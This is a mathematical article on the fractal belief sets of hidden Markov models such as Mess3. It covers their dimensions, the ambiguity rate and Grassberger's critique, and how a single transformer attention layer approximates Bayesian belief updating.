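Mess3 comes closest to an exact Sierpinski triangle near α = 1/3, where all symbols are almost equally likely at every belief and the maps are almost affine. Each map then shrinks the figure by a factor close to ζ, which is 1/2 at x = 1/6. At α = 0.34 and x = 0.1675, the copies meet at a depth of only about 0.5% of the triangle's height, compared with 7% at α = 0.6. But the figure is tiny, since no state's probability rises above 0.347, and the output is almost indistinguishable from rolls of a fair die. The set approaches the exact shape only as it shrinks to a point and the process becomes unpredictable.

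### A survey of 250,000 settings

Jurgens and Crutchfield mapped the overlap over the whole parameter range, using a grid of 500 values of α between 0 and 1 and 500 values of x between 0 and 1/2. For each of the 250,000 resulting models they:

1. generated 10,000 beliefs from a random start and discarded the first 5,000;
2. drew the smallest convex outline around the rest, with a small margin;
3. applied the three maps to this outline and merged the results into a new outline, which could have holes;
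4. repeated the previous step until they had applied the maps three times in all, and measured the area inside;
5. applied each map once more and checked whether the three results intersected.

They found a large region of overlap at x below 0.15 and a small one at x above 0.48. In much of these regions, the overlap covers only a small part of the belief set's area. The formula above puts the edge of the lower region slightly above 0.15 in places, since the touching value of x peaks at about 0.172, near α = 0.41.

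The method can overstate overlap. After three rounds the outline consists of at most 27 pieces, and the check treats each one as solid, so two pieces may intersect even if the beliefs inside them do not coincide.

As with the noisy bit, it matters that we start from an outline of the belief set instead of the entire triangle. For α above 1/3 and x below 1/3, the images of the entire triangle overlap whenever x is below (1 − α)/2. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) illustrates overlap with such images at two settings, though its appendix swaps the labels. The images are separate at α = 0.63 and x = 0.2. They overlap at α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, although the copies of the belief set only touch there.

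### How common fractal belief sets are

Shai and colleagues chose Mess3 for their transformer experiments because its fractal belief set gave them a demanding prediction to test. According to Shai, a hidden Markov model picked at random will also often have infinitely many beliefs arranged in a fractal.

Shai supported this with three plots from Jurgens and Crutchfield, while noting that examples are not a proof. One plot shows Mess3 itself, at α = 0.6 and x = 0.1. The other two show models called "alpha" and "beta", whose matrices have irregular entries such as 0.392 and 0.0192. These two examples are not independent, because beta behaves like alpha about 93% of the time and otherwise emits the first symbol and jumps to a random state. Two of the three further fractals in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* also come from slightly altered versions of alpha.

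Other support in the literature is equally informal. Marzen and Crutchfield call processes that need unlimited memory more "typical" than the rest, and Jurgens and Crutchfield call infinite-state processes "very likely generic", but neither pair sampled models at random. All 250,000 models in the survey belong to the Mess3 family.

The part of the claim about infinitely many beliefs can be proved. Suppose the labelled matrices have only positive entries and are invertible, as randomly drawn matrices almost certainly are. Each map then sends different beliefs to different beliefs but reduces the Hilbert distance between them. If the belief set were finite, each map would permute its points. A permutation of two or more points cannot bring every pair closer together, so the set would be a single point fixed by every map. Random matrices almost never share such a point, so the belief set is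 almost certainly infinite. Each of its copies, however small, then also contains infinitely many beliefs, which makes the set uncountable.

It is harder to determine whether the set has gaps, but gaps are common in both the noisy bit and Mess3. The noisy bit has gaps when p > e(1 − e), which holds over exactly two-thirds of the parameter area where p and e are between 0 and 1/2. In Mess3 with α above 1/3 and x below 1/3, the copies are separate over about 65% of the parameter area.

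For random models with three states and three symbols, the volume argument from the previous section suggests that the Blackwell measure has no density if the determinants of the labelled matrices are typically smaller than 1/81, or about 0.0123. If we draw each state's nine outgoing probabilities uniformly from all lists of nine that sum to 1, the root-mean-square determinant is about 0.0057, less than half the limit. In most such models, beliefs should therefore concentrate on a set with zero area, although, as with the noisy bit, the limit points of that set may still fill a solid region.

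The answer also depends on the size of the alphabet. More symbols mean more maps, whose images can together cover more of the triangle. With three states, the typical determinant reaches the corresponding limit at about six symbols, and beyond that the argument no longer rules out a density.

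## Fractal dimension, randomness and memory

An observer who needs infinitely many beliefs has to round them to store them. The dimension of the belief set describes how quickly the number of rounded beliefs grows as the rounding gets finer. This dimension depends on how much new information each symbol provides and how strongly the updates pull beliefs together.

### Two kinds of dimension

Divide the simplex into boxes of width ε, and let N(ε) be the number of boxes that contain part of the belief set. The box-counting dimension is the limit of

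log N(ε) / log(1/ε)

as ε approaches 0. Halving the width doubles the number of boxes for a line segment and quadruples it for a solid triangle, so their dimensions are 1 and 2. The middle-third Cantor set needs twice as many boxes each time the width shrinks by a factor of three. Its dimension is therefore log 2 / log 3, or about 0.631.

The information dimension also accounts for how often the belief visits each box. It replaces log N(ε) with the entropy of the box, which is the average number of bits needed to record which box the belief is in. If the belief visits all boxes equally often, the two dimensions agree. Otherwise the information dimension can be smaller.

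In the Cantor machine, the coin-tossing model from the previous section, the box-counting and information dimensions are both 0.631 when the coin is fair. If the coin lands on one side 70% of the time, the belief set and its box-counting dimension stay the same. But the information dimension drops to 0.556, because recording the belief three times as precisely takes 0.881 more bits instead of 1.

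The two dimensions also differ for the Simple Nonunifilar Source, whose beliefs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Beliefs near 1/n are about 1/n² apart, so boxes of width ε separate roughly the first 1/√ε of them. The rest lie between 0 and √ε and fill about 1/√ε more boxes. The box-counting dimension is therefore 1/2, which agrees with Marzen and Crutchfield's numerical estimate. The information dimension is 0, because the observer reaches the small beliefs so rarely that the entropy stays finite however small the boxes are.

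### Entropy divided by contraction

For two hidden states, the information dimension follows from the earlier counting argument for the noisy bit, in which about 2^(nH) typical strings of n symbols each confine the belief to an interval of length about 2^(−nχ). If the intervals do not overlap, it takes nH bits to record the belief to this precision, so

information dimension = H/χ

Each new symbol multiplies the number of intervals, while contraction shrinks them. Jurgens and Crutchfield compare this with the baker's map, a standard example of chaos that stretches a square in one direction and squeezes it in the other. Belief updating does not stretch on average, but the random choice of map increases the number of intervals just as stretching would.

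For the Cantor machine with a fair coin, H is 1 bit and χ is log₂ 3, which gives a dimension of 0.631 again. For the noisy bit with p = 0.2 and e = 0.2, where the belief set is also a Cantor set, H is about 0.959 and χ is about 1.462, so the dimension is about 0.66.

When intervals overlap, the ratio H/χ is only an upper bound on the information dimension. For the noisy bit at p = 0.1 and e = 0.2, the belief set is a solid interval with a box-counting dimension of 1, but H/χ is at most 0.86, so the information dimension is below 1.

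### Estimating the entropy rate

The formula requires H. As described earlier, one can estimate H from Blackwell's integral by averaging the observer's uncertainty about the next symbol over one long run. Jurgens and Crutchfield intend the same average, although their printed formula omits the sum over time steps.

A second way to estimate H from the same run is to average the surprise, −log₂ p, of the symbols that occurred, where p is the probability the observer gave to each symbol. This works because the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole string, which is close to 2^(−nH) for a long string. In this sense H is a Lyapunov exponent with its sign reversed, because it measures how quickly the product πT^(z_1) ⋯ T^(z_n) shrinks if the observer never rescales it.

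Blackwell's version is less noisy for Mess3. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the surprise of a single symbol ranges from 1.18 to 1.84 bits, while the uncertainty about the next symbol stays between 1.55 and 1.585 bits. The average is about 1.571 bits.

Jurgens and Crutchfield mapped Mess3's entropy rate over its whole parameter range and found that it varies smoothly, even where the belief set changes from a filled triangle to a fractal to three points. The entropy rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the shape of the belief set.

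### More than two states

With N hidden states, the simplex has N − 1 dimensions, and the updates can contract some directions more than others. There is one Lyapunov exponent for each direction. Let χ_1 ≤ χ_2 ≤ … be the exponents with their signs reversed, so that each is an average contraction in bits per symbol. The Lyapunov dimension is

D = k + (H − χ_1 − … − χ_k) / χ_{k+1}

where k is the largest number for which H − χ_1 − … − χ_k is still positive. If it is positive even after subtracting all N − 1 rates, D is N − 1, the dimension of the whole simplex.

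To see where the formula comes from, take three hidden states. After n symbols there are about 2^(nH) typical cells, each about 2^(−nχ_1) long and 2^(−nχ_2) wide. Cover each cell with squares as wide as the cell, which takes 2^(n(χ_2 − χ_1)) squares. The total is 2^(n(H + χ_2 − χ_1)), and dividing the exponent by nχ_2 gives

1 + (H − χ_1)/χ_2

This is the formula for k = 1. If H is smaller than χ_1, larger squares that each contain a whole cell cover the set more efficiently, and the result is H/χ_1, as for two states.

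In the Sierpinski machine, each symbol has probability 1/3 and each map halves all distances. H is therefore log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585, both contraction rates are 1, and D is 1 + (1.585 − 1)/1 = 1.585, the known dimension of the Sierpinski triangle.

Jurgens and Crutchfield compute D for other models as follows:

1. Write down the map and the probability for each symbol.
2. Estimate H from a long run.
3. Carry N − 1 perpendicular unit vectors along the run. At each step, multiply them by the derivative of the map just applied, record how much each one shrinks, and make them perpendicular and of unit length again. The average logarithms of the shrinkage are the Lyapunov exponents.
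4. Insert the results into the formula for D.
5. Check whether the maps satisfy the open set condition, and if they do not, estimate how much they overlap.

The index k is off by one in the formula given with these steps, but correct in Jurgens and Crutchfield's later paper on the ambiguity rate. In general, D is only an upper bound on the information dimension, but the two are equal under certain technical conditions.

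For Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, where the copies only touch, the volume formula from the earlier section gives χ_1 + χ_2 = 7.106 − 3H, or about 2.39. If χ_1 and χ_2 were equal, D would be 1.31, but they differ slightly, which raises D to about 1.35.

Marzen and Crutchfield instead counted boxes at this setting and estimated a dimension of 1.8. This looks too high, even though a box-counting dimension can exceed the information dimension. The three small triangles that contain the copies cover 63% of the large one, compared with 75% in the Sierpinski triangle, so the dimension should be below the Sierpinski triangle's 1.585. The likely cause is their method, which fits a straight line to the counts for box widths between 1 and 1/300. The same method gave 0.3 for a model equivalent to the Simple Nonunifilar Source with p = 2/3 and q = 1/2, whose true dimension is 0. That model's beliefs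 converge exponentially to a single point, so the number of boxes of width ε grows only in proportion to log(1/ε).

### When the formula overestimates

H measures how quickly the number of strings grows, but the dimension depends on the number of distinguishable beliefs. If different strings lead to the same belief, the formula counts that belief several times.

The extreme case is Mess3 at α = 1/3, where all three maps coincide and the belief set is a single point of dimension 0. H is log₂ 3, and both contraction rates are −log₂ ζ. For x up to about 0.14, H is at least the sum of these rates, so D is 2, the value it would have if the beliefs filled the triangle. At x = 0.15, D is still 1.84.

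The collapse at x = 1/3 causes no such error, because constant maps have infinite contraction rates, which make D equal to 0.

Images can overlap without different strings leading to the same beliefs, so Jurgens and Crutchfield go too far in saying that D is too high whenever the images overlap. In one example from Bárány and colleagues, two maps shrink an interval by the same factor, between 0.5 and about 0.668, so their images overlap. The probability of each map depends on the current point, as in belief updating. For almost every factor in this range, the information dimension is exactly H/χ, or 1 if H/χ is larger than 1. The same holds for other families of maps on a line that meet the transversality condition, so coincidences like the one at α = 1/3 are rare within such a family.

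### The ambiguity rate

To correct the formula in all cases, Jurgens and Crutchfield subtract what they call the ambiguity rate, written here as A. It is the uncertainty about the previous belief and the latest symbol that remains when the current belief is known exactly. Ambiguity has three possible sources:

- two symbols have the same map;
- the maps for two symbols send different beliefs to the same belief;
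- a single map sends different beliefs to the same belief.

With two hidden states, the corrected information dimension is

(H − A)/χ

For more states, Jurgens and Crutchfield conjecture that replacing H with H − A in the formula for D gives the right value.

The paper's first example is the Simple Nonunifilar Source, for which A can be computed exactly. With p = q = 1/2, the observer's belief is 1/(n + 1) after n consecutive 1s. If n is at least 1, this belief determines both the latest symbol and the previous belief, so there is no ambiguity. But a 0 resets the belief to 1, whatever came before. The number of 1s before that 0 was n with probability n/2^(n+1), and this distribution has an entropy of about 2.71 bits. Resets occur in a quarter of all steps, so A is 2.71/4, or about 0.678 bits. This equals the entropy rate, so the dimension is 0, as expected.

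The second example is a noisy bit whose reports sometimes fail to arrive, with two hidden states and three symbols. The bit flips with probability 1/4 at each step. The observer then receives a correct report with probability 1/2, a wrong one with probability 1/4, and no report with probability 1/4. The image for a missing report overlaps the images for both kinds of report.

To estimate A here, Jurgens and Crutchfield divided the range of beliefs into 400 cells and approximated the updates by a Markov chain that moves between cells. For each cell, they computed the probability that each symbol was the most recent, and averaged the entropy of these probabilities over all cells. They found H = 1.5596 bits, A = 0.4499 bits, and a dimension of 0.9815.

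The true dimension is probably 1, because the uncorrected ratio H/χ is about 1.38 and the theorem of Bárány and colleagues suggests that a ratio above 1 usually means a dimension of exactly 1. That would make A about 0.429, close to the numerical estimate.

Jurgens and Crutchfield also varied the probability of a correct report, splitting the remaining probability equally between the wrong and missing reports. The images overlap when the probability of a correct report is between about 0.07 and 0.78, and A rises to about 0.6 near 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the three maps coincide and A equals H. The paper states this equality, but a later passage gives A as zero at 1/3, evidently by mistake.

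### Grassberger's objections

In *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield*, Grassberger (2025) argues that the papers' formalism is not new and that many of their results are wrong. Grassberger is a physicist who began publishing in the 1980s on the memory needed for forecasting. Jurgens and Crutchfield do not appear to have published a reply.

Two of Grassberger's objections concern credit. He correctly notes that the method of updating mixed states is the forward algorithm, a standard procedure for hidden Markov models, and that he and Zambella used it to compute precise entropies in 1988. He also points out that Claude Shannon, whom Jurgens and Crutchfield credit with the idea of ambiguity, used the word only once in his 1948 paper, as a synonym for a quantity that they treat as distinct from ambiguity. Neither objection changes the calculations or their numerical results.

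Another objection is that Jurgens and Crutchfield never merged beliefs that give the same forecasts. This matters for models such as the Cantor machine, where the dimension of the belief set does not measure the memory that prediction requires. The objection does not apply to Mess3 at the settings where different beliefs always give different forecasts.

Grassberger also argues that the set of beliefs is always countable, because a real observer starts at a definite time and has seen only finitely many symbols, and there are only countably many finite strings. Uncountable sets appear only after adding the limit points, just as adding limit points to the fractions gives the real numbers. This is true of an observer who starts from a fixed belief, but it does not change either dimension. Adding limit points leaves the box-counting dimension the same, and the information dimension is a property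 of the Blackwell measure, which Han and Marcus define as the distribution of the belief given the entire infinite past.

The most serious objection concerns the ambiguity rate, A. For the noisy bit with missing reports, Grassberger checked strings of fewer than twelve symbols and found that no two strings of the same length led to the same forecast. He concludes that an optimal forecaster can discard nothing, so A is 0 instead of 0.4499. He thinks Jurgens and Crutchfield mistook an overlap between limit points for an overlap between the beliefs themselves.

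The two values measure different things. If every finite string leads to its own belief, the whole string can be recovered from the exact belief. Each new symbol then adds H bits to what the observer must store, and no information is lost, as Grassberger says. Jurgens and Crutchfield's definition instead assumes an infinite past. Two infinite pasts with different latest symbols can lead to exactly the same belief even if no two finite strings do, so knowing the belief exactly can still leave the latest symbol uncertain.

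Calculating the dimension requires the second version. With A = 0, the formula would give the beliefs a dimension of 1.38, which is impossible on a line, so a correction of at least 0.429 bits is necessary. Grassberger's verdict that all of the ambiguity paper's numerical results are "either trivial or obsolete" is therefore too harsh.

The objection does undermine another use of the ambiguity rate. Jurgens and Crutchfield interpret H − A, about 1.11 bits in this example, as the rate at which a perfect predictor's memory must grow. But if a predictor starts at a definite time and stores its belief exactly, its memory must grow by 1.56 bits with every symbol, at least for the string lengths Grassberger checked.

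Grassberger also thinks many of the dimensions in the earlier paper are wrong for the same reason. The objection does not apply where the copies remain separate when their limit points are included. Where the copies overlap, Jurgens and Crutchfield present D only as an upper bound, which is still correct.

### What the dimension costs a predictor

Marzen and Crutchfield studied a predictor that stores only which box of width ε contains the current belief. The number of boxes it must distinguish grows as (1/ε)^(d_0), where d_0 is the box-counting dimension. The average number of bits it needs grows as d_1 log₂(1/ε), where d_1 is the information dimension. For Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, d_1 is 1.35, so each halving of the box width adds about 1.35 bits.

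To relate this to the quality of prediction, they measure how much information about the future the rounding destroys. Two beliefs in the same box differ by at most a small multiple of ε, and so do the probabilities they give to any future event. Marzen and Crutchfield argue from this that the lost information shrinks at least about as fast as ε. A predictor that can tolerate a loss of δ therefore needs a number of stored beliefs that grows no faster than

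(1/δ)^(d_0)

An alternative is to remember the last L symbols. The number of strings grows exponentially with L while the loss shrinks exponentially, so the memory again grows as a power of 1/δ. The exponent depends on how quickly the influence of old symbols fades. If it fades slowly, the exponent can be arbitrarily large, whereas d_0 can never exceed N − 1. For example, beliefs about a bit that rarely flips and is observed through noise can depend on hundreds of past symbols, but they lie on a line, so their dimension is at most 1.

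The influence of older symbols fades quickly in Mess3, so an observer who remembers only the last few symbols does well. The table shows how much worse this observer does than one who uses the whole past, at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

| Symbols remembered | Strings to distinguish | Extra uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0140 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0031 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.0007 |
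| 3 | 27 | 0.0002 |

Each additional symbol triples the memory and reduces the loss by a factor of more than four, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7. This is well below d_0, which is at least the information dimension of 1.35. But the bound for rounded beliefs is loose. In Mess3 no symbol ever has a probability near zero, so the information lost to a small forecast error is proportional to the square of the error. The loss should therefore shrink roughly as ε², which halves the exponent and makes the two methods about equally efficient.

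The dimension also limits how detailed a model one can learn from data. With T observed symbols, statistical noise hides any loss smaller than about 1/√T, so Marzen and Crutchfield conclude that the data justify at most about T^(d_0/2) distinct beliefs. Countable belief sets need far fewer. For example, when Marzen and Crutchfield fitted models of increasing size to output from the Simple Nonunifilar Source, the average number of inferred states grew only in proportion to log T.

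Grassberger proposes comparing the average information C that a forecaster stores with the extra uncertainty δ in its forecasts, a measure that does not involve the geometry of beliefs. He expects C to grow as a power of 1/δ. Mess3 does not fit this pattern at the setting in the table. Remembering L symbols takes at most 1.585L bits, while δ falls by a factor of more than four with each additional symbol remembered, so C needs to grow only in proportion to log(1/δ).

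## What an attention layer can compute instead

A transformer processes all positions of a string in parallel instead of storing a belief and revising it after each symbol. Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. A single attention layer cannot carry out the full update, but it can add up one correction for each past symbol. For Mess3, this approximation produces its own fractals.

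### How attention combines symbols

A transformer represents each position in the string by a list of numbers, its activation vector. Before the first attention layer, this vector depends only on the symbol at that position and on the position itself. An attention layer consists of one or more heads. Each head computes a query q, a key k and a value vector w from every activation vector, and then adds a weighted sum of value vectors to the activation x_d at each position d:

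x_d + Σ_{s≤d} A_{d,s} w_s

The weight A_{d,s} determines how much the symbol at position s contributes at position d. It depends on how well the query at d matches the key at s:

A_{d,s} = exp(q_d · k_s / √h) / Σ_{s'≤d} exp(q_d · k_{s'} / √h)

Here h is the number of entries in a query. This formula, called the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes the weights for each position d sum to 1. The sums leave out positions after d, so a prediction cannot use later symbols. No sum depends on the result of another, so a computer can calculate them all at the same time.

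### Why one layer cannot apply Bayes' rule

In the first layer, the value vector w_s depends on the symbol at s but not on the symbols before it, whereas a symbol's effect on a Bayesian observer's beliefs depends on both. For Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, changing the second symbol of a string from 1 to 0 raises the probability of state 0 under the full update by 0.419 if the first symbol was 0, by 0.381 if it was 1, and by 0.342 if it was 2. A sum with fixed weights has to raise it by the same amount in all three cases.

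The attention weights can vary with the symbols, because queries and keys can depend on them. This gives a head some flexibility, but not enough to multiply matrices. For a given latest symbol, a first-layer head computes a ratio of two sums, each with one term per position. The full belief is also a ratio, but its numerator is the product πT^(z_1) ⋯ T^(z_d), which has one matrix for each observed symbol.

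Chang and Mehta (2025) proved in *Dual Filter* that the exact belief always equals a constant plus one term per past symbol, provided each symbol's coefficient can depend on the symbols before it. If the coefficients are fixed in advance, the sum becomes a linear predictor like the Wiener filter, a classical tool of signal processing. Chang and Mehta's formula for the exact coefficients involves the beliefs themselves, so they solve it by repeated approximation, in rounds that resemble the layers of a transformer.

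More layers help because a later layer can use what an earlier one computed. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that if each state can depend arbitrarily on the previous one, each step of the recursion needs a higher layer than the step before. A network with a fixed number of layers would then fail on long enough strings. Belief updating is usually easier than this worst case. In Mess3 at the setting above, for example, a network can ignore all but the latest sixteen symbols with almost no loss.

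In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned to closely track the exact beliefs for a hidden Markov model, even on strings 2.5 times as long as its training strings. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive algorithm. However, if the influence of older symbols on the beliefs fades quickly, a network that uses only recent symbols would also do well on longer strings. Either way, the limit described here applies to a single attention layer, not to transformers in general.

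### One correction per symbol

Piotrowski and colleagues asked what the best-motivated update would be for a layer that must treat each symbol separately. Their answer, the constrained update, has three steps:

1. Start from the stationary distribution π.
2. For each past symbol, work out how far that symbol alone would move the belief away from π, and carry this change forward to the present with the transition matrix T.
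3. Add all the changes to π.

If an observer saw only the symbol z_s, the belief right after it would be πT^(z_s) / (πT^(z_s)**1**). By time d the hidden state has made d − s further moves, each of which multiplies the belief by T. The constrained belief is therefore

r_d = π + Σ_{s=1}^{d} [ πT^(z_s)T^(d−s) / (πT^(z_s)**1**) − π ]

where T^(d−s) means T multiplied by itself d − s times. In terms of probabilities, the bracket is the probability of each current state given z_s alone, minus its probability given nothing. It contains no other symbol, so a layer can compute all the brackets in parallel.

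The February 2025 preprint also gives a shorter formula, which it presents as equivalent for processes like Mess3. It rescales each row of T^(z) to sum to 1 and then averages the rows with the weights π. The two formulas are not equal, because a symbol is evidence about both the state the model left and the state it entered. The shorter formula leaves out the evidence about the state the model left, since it weights the previous states as if the observer had not seen the symbol.

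In Mess3 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, observing a 0 raises the probability of state 0 from 0.333 to 0.6 under the longer formula, as Bayes' rule requires, but only to 0.522 under the shorter one. The shorter formula's corrections point in the same directions but are all about 71% as long, so they produce a smaller figure of the same shape. Everything that follows uses the longer formula.

### Mess3 as a chaos game again

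Piotrowski and colleagues plot the constrained beliefs for several settings of Mess3 but do not classify the possible shapes. Rewriting their formula as a recursion gives the classification.

Let u be the deviation of the constrained belief from the uniform one. A single 0 gives the belief (α, (1 − α)/2, (1 − α)/2), so its correction is

v_0 = (α − 1/3) × (1, −1/2, −1/2)

and the corrections v_1 and v_2 have the same entries in a different order. Multiplying by T shrinks any deviation by the factor ζ = 1 − 3x. A symbol that arrived n steps ago therefore contributes ζ^n times its original correction. When a new symbol z arrives, all the old contributions shrink by ζ once more and the new one joins them:

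u_new = ζu_old + v_z

This is an iterated function system with three maps. Unlike the maps of the full update, these are affine, and all three shrink the figure by the same factor in every direction. For x between 0 and 1/3, if symbol z repeats forever, the deviation converges to v_z/(3x), the point that the map for z leaves unchanged. These three points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each new symbol moves the constrained belief a fraction 3x of the way toward one of them. The chaos game for the Sierpinski triangle uses a fraction of one half, which corresponds to x = 1/6.

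At x = 1/6 and α = 2/3, the corners of this triangle are also the corners of the simplex. The constrained update then moves the belief exactly halfway toward certainty about the state that matches the symbol. The full update does the same for the Sierpinski machine.

The parameter α does not affect the shape. It multiplies all three corrections by the same number, so it changes only the size of the figure, and turns it upside down if α is below 1/3. The shape depends on x alone. Broomhead, Montaldi and Sidorov, in *Golden gaskets*, studied exactly this family of maps, with ζ as the shrinking factor, and their results translate as follows:

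| x | ζ | Copies | Area of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 1/6 and 1/3 | below 1/2 | are separate | zero |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | touch at single points | zero |
| between 0.141 and 1/6 | 0.5 to 0.577 | overlap and leave holes | zero |
| between 0.117 and 0.141 | 0.577 to 0.648 | overlap and leave holes | not known for every value |
| between 1/9 and 0.117 | 0.648 to 0.667 | overlap and leave holes | positive |
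| above 0 and up to 1/9 | 2/3 or more | cover the whole triangle | that of the triangle |

The boundary at x ≈ 0.141 comes from comparing areas. Each copy has ζ² times the area of the whole set, so if 3ζ² is below 1, three copies can cover the set only if its area is zero. This condition holds when ζ is below 1/√3, or about 0.577. The last boundary comes from the central hole. The copy at each corner extends a fraction ζ of the triangle's height from that corner. The centre is two-thirds of the height from each corner, so the copies leave it out unless ζ is at least 2/3.

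The figure has infinitely many holes for every x between 1/9 and 1/6. When x is close to 1/9, there is one hole in the centre and three sequences of ever smaller holes that lead to the corners. For larger x, other holes appear, and parts of one copy can cover holes in another, so some pieces of the figure no longer have the same pattern of holes as the whole.

Certain values of x are exceptions. If ζ + ζ² + ζ³ = 1, which happens at x ≈ 0.152, the overlap of two copies is a small copy of the whole set, and every piece has the same pattern of holes. The same is true whenever the first m powers of ζ sum to 1 for some m ≥ 2. For m = 2, ζ is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618, and Broomhead and colleagues call the resulting figures golden gaskets.

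### The dimension at x = 0.15

For separate or touching copies, the dimension of the constrained set is log 3 / log(1/ζ), which is 0.79 at x = 0.25, 1.20 at x = 0.2 and 1.585 at x = 1/6. Overlap can make the dimension smaller than the formula gives. Hochman (2015) proved in *On self-similar sets with overlaps and inverse theorems for entropy in R^d* that this is rare, since the formula, capped at 2, is correct for all ζ between 0 and 1 outside a set of dimension zero. The golden gaskets are among the exceptions. At x ≈ 0.152 the formula gives 1.803, but the true dimension is 1.732 because some different strings of symbols lead to exactly the same place.

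At x = 0.15, ζ is 11/20 and no such coincidences occur. Two strings of equal length can have the same map only if ζ solves a polynomial equation whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. A fraction in lowest terms can solve such an equation only if its denominator is 1, so 11/20 cannot. Hochman's theorem for algebraic numbers then implies that the dimension is exactly log 3 / log(20/11), or about 1.838.

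The constrained set at x = 0.15 is therefore much denser than the full belief set at α = 0.6, whose dimension should be below 1.585. The constrained set's copies overlap, while the full set's copies only touch. The full update shrinks areas more on average, by about 2.39 bits per symbol, compared with 1.72 for the constrained update.

The two updates can differ in either direction. At x = 1/6 and α = 2/3, the constrained copies touch but the full ones are separate. At x = 0.17 and α = 0.4, the full copies overlap slightly but the constrained ones are separate.

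### How the two updates differ

After the symbols 0 and 1 at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the constrained update gives

(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) + 0.55v_0 + v_1 ≈ (0.347, 0.527, 0.127)

whereas the full update gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). Both consider state 1 the most likely and state 2 the least likely, but the constrained update puts too little probability on state 2.

The difference has a simple form in Mess3. Just before the division in Bayes' rule, apart from a factor of 1/3, the full update's weights are

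π + ζu + v_z + 3(ζu)v_z

where the last term multiplies the two deviations entry by entry. The constrained update leaves out this term and the division. In the example, the missing term is about (−0.059, −0.059, 0.029). Adding it to the constrained belief gives (0.288, 0.468, 0.156), and dividing by the total, 0.912, gives the full belief.

Without the product, a symbol has the same effect whether or not the observer expected it. The table shows the probability of state 0 during a run of 0s.

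| Number of 0s | Full update | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.872 |
| 5 | 0.815 | 0.896 |
| no end | 0.818 | 0.926 |

Under the full update, each further 0 adds less because the observer already considers state 0 likely. The constrained update adds v_0 in full each time, so only the fading of old corrections limits the total. At this setting, predictions from the constrained belief are only slightly worse. Even after an endless run of 0s, they leave the observer with only about 0.0016 bits of extra uncertainty about the next symbol.

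The constrained update can also give old evidence too much weight relative to new evidence. After 0001, the full update gives about (0.412, 0.441, 0.147), while the constrained update gives (0.472, 0.464, 0.064). State 0 is therefore still the most likely under the constrained update, whereas under the full update at this setting, the most likely state always matches the latest symbol.

### Probabilities below zero

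The entries of a constrained belief always sum to 1, because the entries of each correction sum to 0. Nothing in the formula keeps them positive, however. For α above 1/3 and x between 0 and 1/3, the lowest value that any entry approaches is the one for state 1 during an endless run of 0s:

1/3 − (α − 1/3)/(6x)

This is negative if α − 1/3 exceeds 2x. The triangle of constrained beliefs then extends outside the simplex, and a long enough run of one symbol takes the constrained belief there.

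At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, every constrained belief is a valid probability distribution because α − 1/3 (0.267) is less than 2x (0.3). At x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, where Farrugia-Roberts trained transformers, two 0s in a row are enough to give states 1 and 2 "probabilities" of −0.14 each. An endless run of 0s would give state 0 a value of 3.78.

Piotrowski and colleagues describe the constrained belief as a distribution over hidden states. For α and x in the ranges above, this is true only when α − 1/3 is at most 2x. Their geometric comparison does not require this condition, since activations are points in a vector space and need not be probabilities. But when the constrained belief falls outside the simplex, some later part of the network has to map it back into the simplex before it can be used as a forecast.

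### When the approximation is accurate

The missing product in Mess3 contains two deviations, both proportional to α − 1/3 when α is close to 1/3. Halving α − 1/3 therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. In the example with the symbols 0 and 1, the error in the probability of state 0 falls from 0.031 at α = 0.6 to 0.007 at α = 0.467.

The same holds for any hidden Markov model whose symbols say little about the hidden state. Write each labelled matrix as

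T^(z) = c_z(T + εM_z)

where c_z is a fixed probability for symbol z, M_z describes how the symbol depends on the states, and ε is small. The full belief is the rescaled product of these matrices. Multiplying out and keeping only the terms with at most one factor of ε gives

π + ε Σ_s πM_{z_s}T^(d−s)

before rescaling, because πT = π. After rescaling, this is the same as the constrained update up to terms of order ε². The constrained update thus keeps the evidence from each symbol separately and drops the evidence from pairs, triples and longer combinations. This also counts against the shorter formula in the preprint. For very weak symbols in Mess3, its corrections are too short by a factor of 1 − ζ², or about 0.70 at x = 0.15, so it misses the full update even to first order.

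This explains why the two updates' thresholds for overlap agree as α approaches 1/3. In the full update, Mess3's copies touch at x = α(1 − α)/(1 + α), which approaches 1/6 in that limit. In the constrained update, they touch at x = 1/6 for every α except 1/3. For the noisy bit, the constrained update gives, up to scale, the sum ±1 ± λ ± λ² ± … with λ = 1 − 2p, whatever the error rate e. It leaves gaps only if p is above 1/4, whereas the full update leaves gaps if p is above e(1 − e). At p = 0.2 and e = 0.2, for example, the full beliefs form a Cantor set and the constrained ones fill an interval.

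The approximation is useless when all the evidence lies in combinations of symbols, as in the Random-Random-XOR process. Starting from π, an observer who sees only a single 0 rules out the state recording a first bit of 1 and doubles the probability of the state recording a first bit of 0, while the other probabilities stay the same. One step later this change has no effect, because both states lead to the two possible XOR states with equal probability, so every correction except the latest symbol's is zero. The constrained update always assigns probability 1/2 to each possible next symbol, and it reaches only two beliefs after the first symbol, while the full update reaches 36 in all.

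### Information that the sum loses

A transformer usually follows attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the activation vector at each position separately. In principle, an MLP could turn constrained beliefs into full ones. For Mess3 with x between 1/6 and 1/3 and α other than 1/3, the constrained copies are separate, so the exact constrained belief determines the entire past and therefore the full belief.

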